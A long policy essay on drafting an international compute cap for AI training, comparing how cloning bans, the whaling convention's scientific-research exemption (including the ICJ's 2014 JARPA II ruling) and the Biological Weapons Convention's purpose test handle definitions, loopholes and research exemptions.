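A better definition could do little about people who worked where no ban applied, or said they did. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born outside the United States. It never allowed the DNA test that would have shown whether she was a clone. The American fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women, reportedly at a clinic in the Middle East, without a lasting pregnancy. Outside scientists couldn't verify either claim.

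Scientists have since found ways to get stem cells to arrange themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, without fertilisation or nuclear transfer. These structures are known as stem-cell embryo models. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research divided them into "integrated" models, which represented the whole embryo, and "non-integrated" ones, which needed less oversight. By 2025 the models had improved so much that the society dropped the distinction. Its new guidelines require oversight for every three-dimensional model, and forbid researchers to implant one in a uterus or grow one towards viability.

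Heritable gene editing exposes a different gap. Scientists alter the DNA of an embryo, usually one made by ordinary fertilisation, and the resulting child can pass on the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first such births in 2018. American law bars regulators from considering a trial, but in 2025 American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics set out to develop the technique. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

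An edited embryo is still the product of fertilisation, so implanting one breaks neither Missouri's cloning ban nor Britain's emergency Act of 2001. Missouri's ban on implanting "anything other than" the product of fertilisation would probably cover embryo models, although nobody had them in mind in 2006. Britain's 2008 list of permitted embryos rules out both edited embryos and embryo models.

### Technique, product or purpose

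A drafter can define a banned activity by its technique, its product or its purpose. Techniques are the easiest for drafters to describe and for inspectors to recognise, but inventors can replace them, as happened under the 1990 Act. An AI ban that covered only "pretraining" would fail in the same way.

A definition based on the product still applies when the method changes, but people then argue about what counts as the product. Britain's current definition is circular, since it says that an embryo is a live human embryo. Australia's is easier to test. It depends partly on whether an entity could develop to the stage normally reached at about 14 days, and Australian regulators have decided that some embryo models qualify. But the surest way to find out whether an entity could develop that far is to grow it. A ban on training any AI with a stated dangerous ability has the same weakness, because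 the surest way to find out whether an AI would have the ability is to train it.

Defining a ban by purpose often comes closest to what people object to, but purpose is also the hardest criterion to check. A researcher and someone trying to clone a baby use the same technique to make the same product, and their work differs only at implantation. Missouri dealt with this by making implantation, which can be observed, the banned act. The equivalent act in AI would be releasing a model, and parts of the EU's AI Act work roughly like that, since a company's duties depend on placing a model on the market.

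That is too late for a compute cap, because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever selling access. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that even in Europe, companies can't assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope. A cap should therefore apply to training itself, defined as any computation that changes a model's weights or produces material used to change them, whatever the developer calls it.

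### What counts towards one total

That definition still needs rules for which compute to count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for post-training and for synthetic data, which models generate for use in training. In distillation, a related method, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher".

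An invented example shows how much a careless rule could miss. Suppose a teacher that uses 10¹² weights per token writes 10¹² tokens of training text, and a student with 10¹⁰ weights then trains on them once:

generating the text: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

training the student: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

If only the student model's own training counted, the developer would report about 3% of the computation. That amount would be far below the strictest proposed cap, although the full total would exceed it.

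The European Commission covers much of this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they throw away, so a developer who generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. If they merge models or start from existing weights, they add the compute that went into those weights.

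But training the teacher doesn't count, and neither does training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can also leave out evaluations and exploratory research. The total they report only has to be accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable for a law that requires paperwork but lenient for a ban.

When another company modifies the model, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, because any changes it makes later count as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

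The same operations can therefore add to a model's total or start a separate count, depending on who pays for them. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute to the same weights, one after another. The final model would have taken 1.9 times the original amount, yet none of the three would have passed the one-third line. That does limited harm in Europe, where the rule mainly spares small firms from documentation, but the same rule would be a serious loophole in a treaty. The European guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Euronews reported that the Commission's powers to enforce these documentation duties took effect in August 2026.

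Under California's simpler law, SB 53, the compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the threshold for a new model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so developers would have to argue about whether these are part of the "training run".

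| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Suggested rule for a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the original developer | Counts | Counts | Count it |
| Post-training by another company | Separate, with duties above one-third of the original compute | Counts with the original run | Add it to the model's total |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Count it |
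| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | Require approval if the teacher exceeds the cap |
| Merged models and linked runs | Earlier training counts | Covers later modifications; merging not mentioned | Add all earlier training, once |
| Exploratory experiments | Don't count | Not mentioned | Limit separately |

Under the suggested rules, a model's compute history would pass from one set of weights to the next. A company that buys or downloads a model would inherit its compute total, and a company that merges two models would inherit both totals. Developers would need to record which earlier models each model was built from, and an old model without records would need an official estimate of its compute.

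It is harder to decide how much of a teacher model's training compute should count toward the total for a student trained on its outputs. Counting all of it would make even a tiny student illegal if its teacher was above the cap, including teachers that existed before the treaty. Counting none of it would let developers pass abilities from those older models to new ones with fairly little compute. Requiring approval to use teachers above the cap is a compromise, but inspectors could miss violations because they can't reliably tell from a student's weights where its training text came from.

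Adding up the compute used to train a model's ancestors also doesn't cover separate models that work together. A developer could train specialised models, each below the cap, and run them as one system without merging their weights. A drafter could count models together if a developer trains them under a common plan to operate as a unit, but the definition would then depend on purpose again.

### Separating capabilities research from other work

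Even a perfect count of each model's training compute would leave out most of the compute that companies use to improve AI. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest can go to experiments that find better training methods, and those methods weaken a fixed cap. This is why some researchers now want to limit the share of a company's compute that it uses to make AI more capable.

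Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and publish how they divide their compute, with outside auditors to check. They count work as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and the internal inference that supports these. They define non-capabilities R&D as research with minimal positive effects on capabilities.

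In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restrictions, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute. Serving customers takes 19%, while safeguard classifiers (systems that watch for misuse) and non-capabilities research take 4% each. Another 2% goes to serving customers in conversations that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen add this to the capabilities share, bringing it to 66%, because otherwise a company could collect training data and count the compute as customer service.

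In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a 15% cap on capabilities work. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail and admit that a precise definition is hard to give. They think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work can greatly increase capabilities.

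Counting mixed work as capabilities work is the most useful part of this definition, because an auditor only has to determine what an experiment could improve, not why the researcher ran it. But it would also restrict a good deal of real safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models both safer and more useful, so all of it would count against the capabilities budget. Read literally, the word "any" could even cover studies of how models work internally, if someone later used the findings to train better models.

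The more common this overlap is, the more it matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the fixed-share rules Gan tested, little is lost by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. A treaty that sets such shares would therefore depend on classifying safety and capability research correctly.

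Other proposals categorize AI work differently. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests reporting AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference separately, which would show a regulator how much work a company had moved from one category to another. The Institute for Progress would name the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that pass a threshold to move resources to other work. This narrower approach would interfere less with harmless work, but a list of risky activities can go out of date, as the 1990 Act did.

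The simplest rule would not require classifying research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, includes one such option, a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on inference. The inference would have to serve outside customers, because a company's own inference can generate training data. This rule would also stop safety research that needs large amounts of compute, so it suits an emergency of a few months better than a treaty meant to last for years. For such a treaty, drafters could use Dean and Larsen's broad definition and have a technical body publish rulings on borderline projects, so that companies know which budget an experiment will use before they start it.

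## Research exemptions: whaling under scientific permits

A compute cap would restrict some research but would probably exempt some too, since governments want the knowledge and may refuse to sign without an exemption. The whaling convention exempts research completely, and Japan used that exemption to hunt in the Antarctic in every season but one from 1987 to 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, ruled against one of Japan's whaling programmes.

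### Article VIII

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) traces the exemption to a 1937 whaling agreement. It became Article VIII of the 1946 convention, which lets a government grant its nationals special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is "exempt from the operation of this Convention", so neither the moratorium nor the whale sanctuary around Antarctica applies to it.

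Article VIII also requires permit holders to process the carcasses "so far as practicable" and use the proceeds as their government directs. This prevents waste, but it also means that a research fleet supplies the meat market much as a commercial fleet does. Governments must report each permit to the IWC at once and, as far as practicable, send in their research results at least once a year.

The clause does not define scientific research or limit how many whales a country may take for it. About 40 international environmental agreements mention scientific research without defining it (Mangel 2016, *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice*). The drafters may have seen no need for a limit. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian scientist who testified for Japan, told the International Court of Justice that Birger Bergersen, who had worked on the clause, expected a country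 to take fewer than ten whales for science.

The Soviet Union also killed whales under Article VIII, in the decades when its fleets were falsifying their commercial catch reports. The convention leaves each government to enforce the rules on its own nationals, so the IWC could not punish anyone who misused a permit.

### Japan's Antarctic programmes

Japan objected to the 1982 moratorium in time to avoid being bound by it, but withdrew the objection in 1986 under threat of American trade sanctions. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began JARPA, the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation set up in 1987 that the government supervised and subsidised. Sales of the meat helped pay for the research.

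Japan first planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke target to 300, saying that a longer programme could get accurate results from smaller samples. In 1995 it raised the target to 400, plus or minus 10%. Over 18 years the fleet killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

Australia later argued that JARPA was commercial whaling under the guise of science. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". A study group commissioned by the government recommended scientific whaling in 1984 for the same reason. Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context, and that it had wanted to start collecting data as soon as possible because the IWC had justified the moratorium by a lack of data and had promised to review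 it.

Japan's explanation fits the text of the moratorium, but it is less clear whether JARPA's data helped. Australia said JARPA's main purpose was to estimate how likely a minke whale was to die of natural causes in a given year. In 1994 the IWC agreed on a new method of setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which in Australia's view made that estimate unnecessary. Japan disagreed, and said that in 2010 the IWC's Scientific Committee had accepted an estimate based on JARPA's data. The Court did not decide who was right, because Australia had challenged only the programme that followed JARPA.

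That programme, JARPA II, began in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA. Japan wanted to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track the boundaries between stocks and improve the rules for managing minke whales. The plan, which had no end date, was to kill 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year.

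### Review without a veto

Since 1979 the Schedule has required governments to show proposed permits to the Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee can comment, but the International Court of Justice noted that it "has not been empowered to make any binding assessment". Governments nominate most of its members, and when the members disagree, the committee generally doesn't adopt the majority view. A few scientists who supported a proposal could therefore usually prevent a formal finding against it.

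Nick Gales, a government scientist who testified for Australia, thought the arguments had damaged the review. In the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, he recalls that people often dismissed criticism as political or as opinion, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides. Gales was hardly neutral, but the committee seldom ruled against anyone, so its members had little reason to risk a quarrel.

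The full International Whaling Commission could only make recommendations. In a 1997 resolution, it recalled that it had asked Japan not to issue a permit for minke whales in the North Pacific and to redesign its research so that it didn't require killing. Japan had a duty to consider such requests but could lawfully refuse them. The Court later held that resolutions passed without Japan's support could not settle what Article VIII meant.

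The International Whaling Commission also improved its guidelines for research proposals. Under its *Revised Annex P* (2012), governments should submit proposals at least six months before the committee's annual meeting and quantify their objectives where possible. This gave reviewers more to examine but no power to refuse a permit. A three-quarters vote could not give them that power either, because such votes change only the Schedule, and Article VIII is in the convention itself and overrides everything else in it.

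### The Court's two-part test

Australia sued Japan in May 2010 after, by Mangel's account, nearly 25 years of diplomacy. Both countries had agreed in advance to let the Court hear most disputes between them. The judges unanimously rejected Japan's argument that this dispute fell under an exception for maritime boundaries.

Japan at first wanted the judges to check only whether its decision to issue the permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It then set out two questions:

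1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research, meaning that the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

A programme has to pass both parts, and the Court expected the government that issued the permit to explain its reasons.

The first part was easy to meet. Australia had asked Marc Mangel, an American mathematical biologist, to say what scientific research requires. As Australia presented his view, research needs achievable objectives, suitable methods (with killing as a last resort), peer review and no harm to the stocks. The Court thought these criteria described what one expert regarded as good research, and declined to adopt them or offer its own definition. It called JARPA II's work broadly scientific because the researchers collected and analysed data systematically.

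The Court also declined to decide the case on officials' motives. Governments often have several goals for one policy, so a wish to keep the whaling fleet employed would not by itself disqualify a programme, but the research alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat to fund the research, as long as it didn't kill extra whales to raise money.

For the second part, the Court examined seven features of JARPA II:

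| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Reasonable for some data, but Japan showed no study of how far other methods could replace killing |
| Scale of the killing | About twice JARPA's minke target, although the two programmes had similar aims |
| Method of choosing sample sizes | Japan left most of the important choices unexplained |
| Targets against actual catch | Catches fell far short, yet Japan never revised the plan |
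| Time frame | No end date, where interim targets would have been more appropriate |
| Scientific output | Limited |
| Cooperation with other researchers | Little evidence of any |

A judge asked Japan what analysis it had done of non-lethal methods. Japan cited a one-page summary of a disagreement within the Scientific Committee in 1997 and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. According to the paper, whale research is costly, so lethal methods "which could recover the cost" were more desirable. The Court took this as a sign that funding had influenced the design.

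### How Japan arrived at 850 whales

Much of the case was about statistics. Suppose researchers want to know whether the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant is falling. The number of whales they need depends on how small a change they want to detect and how many years they are willing to take. Japan's calculations assumed that 90% were pregnant at the start. Detecting a fall of 1.5% a year required 663 whales annually over six years, but only 87 annually over 12 years. In a six-year study, detecting a fall of 1% a year required 1,617 whales annually, and detecting a fall of 2% required 348.

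These figures roughly follow a simple rule:

whales needed per year ∝ 1 ÷ (yearly change² × years³)

Doubling the length of the study cuts the required yearly sample about eightfold, and looking for a change twice as large cuts it about fourfold. Someone who already has a number of whales in mind can therefore choose a study period and a rate of change that produce it, as Australia accused Japan of doing.

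Japan didn't refute the accusation convincingly. It gave several reasons for choosing a six-year research period for minke whales but withdrew one, and its own expert, Walløe, called the period arbitrary. He thought the total was of the right magnitude but didn't give the Court his calculations. The research plan used six measurements to set the minke target. For five of them, it gave no comparable explanation of why researchers needed to detect one rate of change rather than another, and the choices consistently led to a sample of about 850 whales. The Court said that this lack of transparency didn't prove the choices were unscientific, but that it lent support to Australia's account.

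The plans for fin whales and humpbacks further weakened Japan's scientific case. Japan said it needed more minke whales than before because it was now modelling competition between species, which also meant killing the other two. It used a 12-year period to calculate sample sizes for fin whales and humpbacks. Even then, it calculated that it needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a given change in the age at which they mature, but it planned to take 50. The fleet's factory ship also couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard, and most fin whales lived north of the research area.

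The actual catches were smaller still:

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 0 | None |

Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. It blamed the minke shortfall on a fire aboard the factory ship and on sabotage by the activist group Sea Shepherd. The Court accepted that sabotage might have contributed in some seasons, but noted that the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also said that smaller samples could still give useful results if the research took longer or the results were less precise. That argument made it harder for Japan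 to explain why it had planned to take 850.

By the time of the judgment, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could name only two peer-reviewed papers that had come out of it. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's objectives. Japan argued that it was too early to judge the output because the Scientific Committee had not yet carried out its first periodic review, but the first six-year phase had ended in 2011.

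On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It also held that the moratorium covers any whaling that is neither research nor aboriginal subsistence hunting, so Japan had broken it, and Australia didn't have to prove that JARPA II was commercial. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for that programme. However, it found by 13 votes to 3 that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the Scientific Committee for review.

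### Japan's defence and the dissents

Japan had a strong case on the text. Article VIII expressly permits killing, and it requires permit holders to process the carcasses where they can. Selling part of a research catch is common in fisheries science. The ships followed routes fixed in advance, even through waters with few whales, and took at most two animals at random from each group, which a commercial hunt would have had little reason to do. Australia also didn't claim that the planned catch would harm the stocks. Even if Japan hoped its research would help end the moratorium, the moratorium provided for a review based on the best scientific advice.

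The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) sets out several of the main arguments against the ruling, made by the Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada. He emphasised that the convention aims to sustain both whale stocks and the whaling industry, and does not include the idea of a permanent ban. On this view, a government that collects data under Article VIII is helping to carry out the convention. Owada thought the Court should presume good faith and require Australia to prove that the programme was unreasonable. He also accused the majority of misusing a standard from World Trade Organization law. Under that standard, judges consider whether respectable science supports a government's decision, and are expressly barred from making their own scientific assessment.

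Ronny Abraham, the French judge, objected that a list of doubts could not show that the programme wasn't for research. He would have ruled against Japan only if its methods had plainly failed to match its aims. He also thought that deciding what an activity was "for" required looking at the government's real aims, and that the majority was implicitly accusing Japan of bad faith. Mohamed Bennouna, the Moroccan judge, added that nobody ran JARPA II for profit and that the Court had taken over the Scientific Committee's job.

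The fourth dissenter, Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, found it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research but not be "for purposes of" research. He also argued that the moratorium covers only commercial whaling, so the Court should have required proof that JARPA II was commercial. Yet he might have gone further than the majority in wanting the Court to consider whether the convention's shift towards conservation had narrowed the right to issue lethal research permits.

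Yusuf's paradox can be answered, because a programme can include real research and still kill several times as many whales as the research needs, with the extra killing serving some other purpose. Abraham's objection is harder to dismiss, because much of the judgment concerns explanations that Japan failed to give. But Japan had designed the programme and knew how it had chosen its sample sizes. If the Court had required Australia to prove the real reasons for them, a government could have protected itself by keeping fewer records.

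Kenneth Keith, a New Zealander in the majority, described the test in a way that partly answers Owada's concern. He thought the Court should ask whether coherent scientific reasoning supports a programme's central features, not whether the programme is the best possible one. He found no sign that Japan had seriously considered non-lethal methods or its sample sizes.

### NEWREP-A

Japan cancelled JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In November 2014 it proposed a successor, the New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean (NEWREP-A). According to RNZ (2015), the program's two main objectives were to study the biology of minke whales and their ecosystem, and it would kill up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. It addressed several of the Court's criticisms by leaving out fin whales and humpbacks and setting an end date.

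The International Whaling Commission had meanwhile adopted the Court's test. In *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), it told its Scientific Committee to advise whether the design and implementation of research programmes were reasonable in relation to their objectives. It also asked governments to issue no new permits until the commission had considered the committee's report. The commission met only every two years, so Japan would have had to wait until late 2016.

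A panel of experts met in Tokyo in February 2015 to review the plan, chosen under rules that the International Whaling Commission said were meant to ensure balance and relevant expertise. The panel concluded that Japan hadn't shown a need to kill whales, and RNZ reported that the panel asked for two or three more years of work on the question. Japan did some of that work within weeks. In June, the Fisheries Agency of Japan and Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) emphasised that the committee saw substantial progress on several recommendations. The ministry's table of responses, *Main items pointed out by the IWC's Scientific Committee (SC)*, shows that the committee also wanted more collaboration on evaluating non-lethal techniques. Japan promised to work with outside researchers, and the fleet sailed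 that December, killing 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons.

Australia couldn't take the new programme, NEWREP-A, to the Court. On 6 October 2015, two months before the fleet left, Japan notified the UN that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about researching, conserving or using living resources of the sea. Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) pointed out that this prevented any challenge to NEWREP-A there. States accept the Court's jurisdiction voluntarily, so the step was lawful.

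Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs justified the change by pointing to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures for settling disputes. Those procedures can lead to binding rulings, so Japan's whaling could still be challenged before a tribunal. But the tribunal would start from the convention's general duty to cooperate in conserving marine mammals, and might never decide whether a permit satisfied Article VIII. No state brought such a case, so no court ruled on whether NEWREP-A was reasonable.

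In 2016 the IWC voted for closer scrutiny of research permits. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* reported that a standing IWC committee would issue them, with the applicant present only as an observer. But the convention gives governments the power to issue permits, and a resolution can't take it away, so the committee could only advise. Nicolas Entrup, a consultant to the Swiss group OceanCare, told the outlet that everything depended on goodwill and that he doubted Japan was ready to show it.

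### Sei whale meat and the wildlife-trade convention

Japan also ran research whaling in the North Pacific, where its catch included sei whales. That catch was subject to a different treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which forbids trade in the most endangered species for "primarily commercial purposes". CITES treats landing an animal caught on the high seas as a form of trade, and the country where it is landed must issue a certificate. Japan had opted out of these rules for several kinds of whale, but not for North Pacific sei whales.

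From 2017, Japan's programme allowed whalers to take up to 134 sei whales a year, and the meat was sold. In October 2018 the CITES Standing Committee, which oversees compliance between full meetings of the members, found that Japan had broken CITES by landing the meat for primarily commercial purposes. Guidance that CITES members adopted in 1985 treats a use as primarily commercial unless its non-commercial side clearly predominates, and researchers needed only a small part of each whale. Japan had argued that the whaling convention required it to process the carcasses, but after the finding it stopped landing sei whales from the high seas.

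The committee reached this result by asking what happened to the product, without examining sample sizes. That is far easier to establish than how many whales a study needs. The committee could also recommend that other members suspend wildlife trade with Japan, a more immediate threat than any the IWC could make.

### Repairing the exemption

Article VIII's worst fault is that the government that wants the whales also issues the permit. The right to sell the meat makes this worse, because a larger sample brings in more money and the article sets no limit on sample size. An international body that could refuse permits would have dealt with the conflict of interest. Sending the proceeds somewhere other than the research institute would have reduced the incentive to kill more whales, even if Japan had kept issuing its own permits.

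The lack of a definition of research did less harm than one might expect, because the Court instead asked Japan to justify its catch numbers. That is probably a better safeguard than a definition, since a whaling institute can satisfy almost any definition of science by collecting data. Under this test, governments can also no longer decide for themselves what Article VIII allows. Because the Court read the moratorium as covering everything outside the exemptions, a programme that fails the test is automatically banned.

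But the judges applied this test only after JARPA II had run for nine seasons, too late to prevent much, and Japan could answer many of their criticisms with a better plan. NEWREP-A set a target of 333 whales a year, about 60% below JARPA II's target but more than JARPA II had caught in 2010–11 (170) or 2012–13 (103). If reviewers with the power to refuse a permit had applied the same test before Japan issued one, they could have demanded the missing calculations in 2005.

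Two of the remaining weaknesses lie outside the test. Japan kept the exemption while withdrawing from the jurisdiction of the court that had limited it. A treaty can prevent this by allowing only members that accept a tribunal's jurisdiction to use the exemption. The drafters also put the exemption in the part of the convention that members can't amend by vote, so the IWC could set every commercial catch limit to zero but could not set a limit for research.

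## Exempting safety and defence research from a compute cap

### The purpose test in the bioweapons ban

The whaling convention exempts research in a separate article, while the Biological Weapons Convention makes purpose part of the ban itself. Article I (reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*) forbids a state to develop, make or keep biological agents unless it can justify their types and quantities for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article's second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work.

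Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a vaccine laboratory may be able to justify holding a small sample of a dangerous microbe, but not a warehouse full of it. Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The permitted purposes can cover vaccines, protective clothing and air filters, but the treaty doesn't define "peaceful purposes" or set numerical limits on quantities.

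A list of forbidden microbes would have stopped vaccine research and soon gone out of date. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) that the convention's purpose test still works for gene editing and pathogens designed by AI, which the drafters could not have foreseen. But they also point out that intent is hard to prove and that states disagree about what the ban covers. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest in 1996, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention didn't cover insects.

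Britain's 1969 draft would also have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, American and Soviet negotiators left research out of the ban. CNTR Monitor, a German arms-control publication, presumes they did so because a ban on particular kinds of research could also have blocked useful medical work.

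Leitenberg found that the Soviet weapons programme, British, Russian and American defence work, and civilian medicine all used the same techniques, often on the same microbes. David Huxsoll, who commanded the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, told the Senate in 1989 that vaccine and weapons work diverge only after the basic research. Vaccine makers then try to weaken a microbe, while weapon makers try to make it more harmful, produce far more of it and find ways to spread it.

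An outsider who sees only the early work has to guess its purpose from the country's reputation, and can guess wrong. In 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused a German military laboratory of offensive research because the laboratory held bacteria with added genes for antibiotic resistance. The strain had come from a Swedish laboratory, where scientists had used the genes as ordinary research markers.

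### Three secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret US biodefence projects. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger 2001), the agency feared the bomb was for sale and had failed to buy one. In Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether others could do the same unnoticed. The plant made only harmless substitutes for a weapon agent.

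The third project, Jefferson, was a plan to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax and test the American vaccine against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. The Pentagon said in September that it had not yet made the strain, and gave final approval in October.

The White House said all this work was defensive and fully complied with the convention. CIA lawyers had approved Clear Vision, and officials pointed out that the model bomb had no fuse. The government could also cite its own 1969 policy memorandum, which limited the American programme to defence but allowed research into "offensive aspects" where necessary to work out what defences the country needed.

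Critics replied that a defensive purpose could not justify a bomb. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, stressed that the treaty's paragraph on delivery equipment has no exemption for protective purposes, and that "designed" can't mean "intended". Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, gives the example of stirring paint with a rifle, which is a peaceful use of something still designed as a weapon. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, also said the treaty was never meant to permit delivery devices for defence.

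Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely breach and Bacchus questionable at best. He thinks Jefferson was probably closer to being lawful, because it was meant to copy a known threat in very small quantities. He notes that an American criminal statute exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes, which may have led officials to believe the treaty did too.

The United States had declared none of the three projects to the other parties. In 1986 the parties had agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, and they later added their biodefence programmes, but the commitment was not legally binding. According to Leitenberg, the American submissions left out the CIA and the Energy Department. Even the White House official who oversaw biological weapons issues did not know about two of the projects.

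Weeks before the disclosures, the United States had rejected the draft inspection protocol. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the final compromise text, which would have required states to declare biodefence facilities and accept visits to some of them. The Pentagon denied that the secret projects had anything to do with the rejection. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence.

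In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations proposed a code of conduct under which states would disclose the type and location of all biodefence work but could keep the results confidential. Rosenberg thought such declarations, combined with inspections, would largely dispel suspicion. The bargain seems reasonable, and it would have covered all three projects without revealing any weakness in American defences.

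Bijl and colleagues would go further and rate laboratories on their conduct, so that nobody has to prove intent. Inspectors would score each site from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and could average the four scores. However, a laboratory that scored 1 on the first three and 4 on transparency, because it refused all audits, would average 1.75, which is nearer to "probably peaceful" than to "suspicious". Under a compute cap, a laboratory that refuses inspection should lose its exemption, whatever its other scores.

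### Which exemptions the draft treaties grant

Governments negotiating a compute cap will probably ask for exemptions for safety research, for medicine and science, for military and intelligence use, and for an international laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a council of member states grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. Miotti's 2023 draft has no such procedure. Both drafts set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

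| Exemption | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti's 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Council may exempt safety evaluations | None |
| Medicine and science | Council may exempt medical technology | None |
| Military and intelligence use | Not mentioned, but the council may exempt other activities judged safe | Ban expressly covers military AI |
| International laboratory | None | A future agency would research powerful AI; the text doesn't say whether it may exceed the cap |

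Much safety research would need no exemption, because researchers can test existing models, or study how they work internally, without training anything. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new training run of 10²³ FLOP would need approval but would not breach the cap. The difficult cases are experiments whose results might hold only for very large models.

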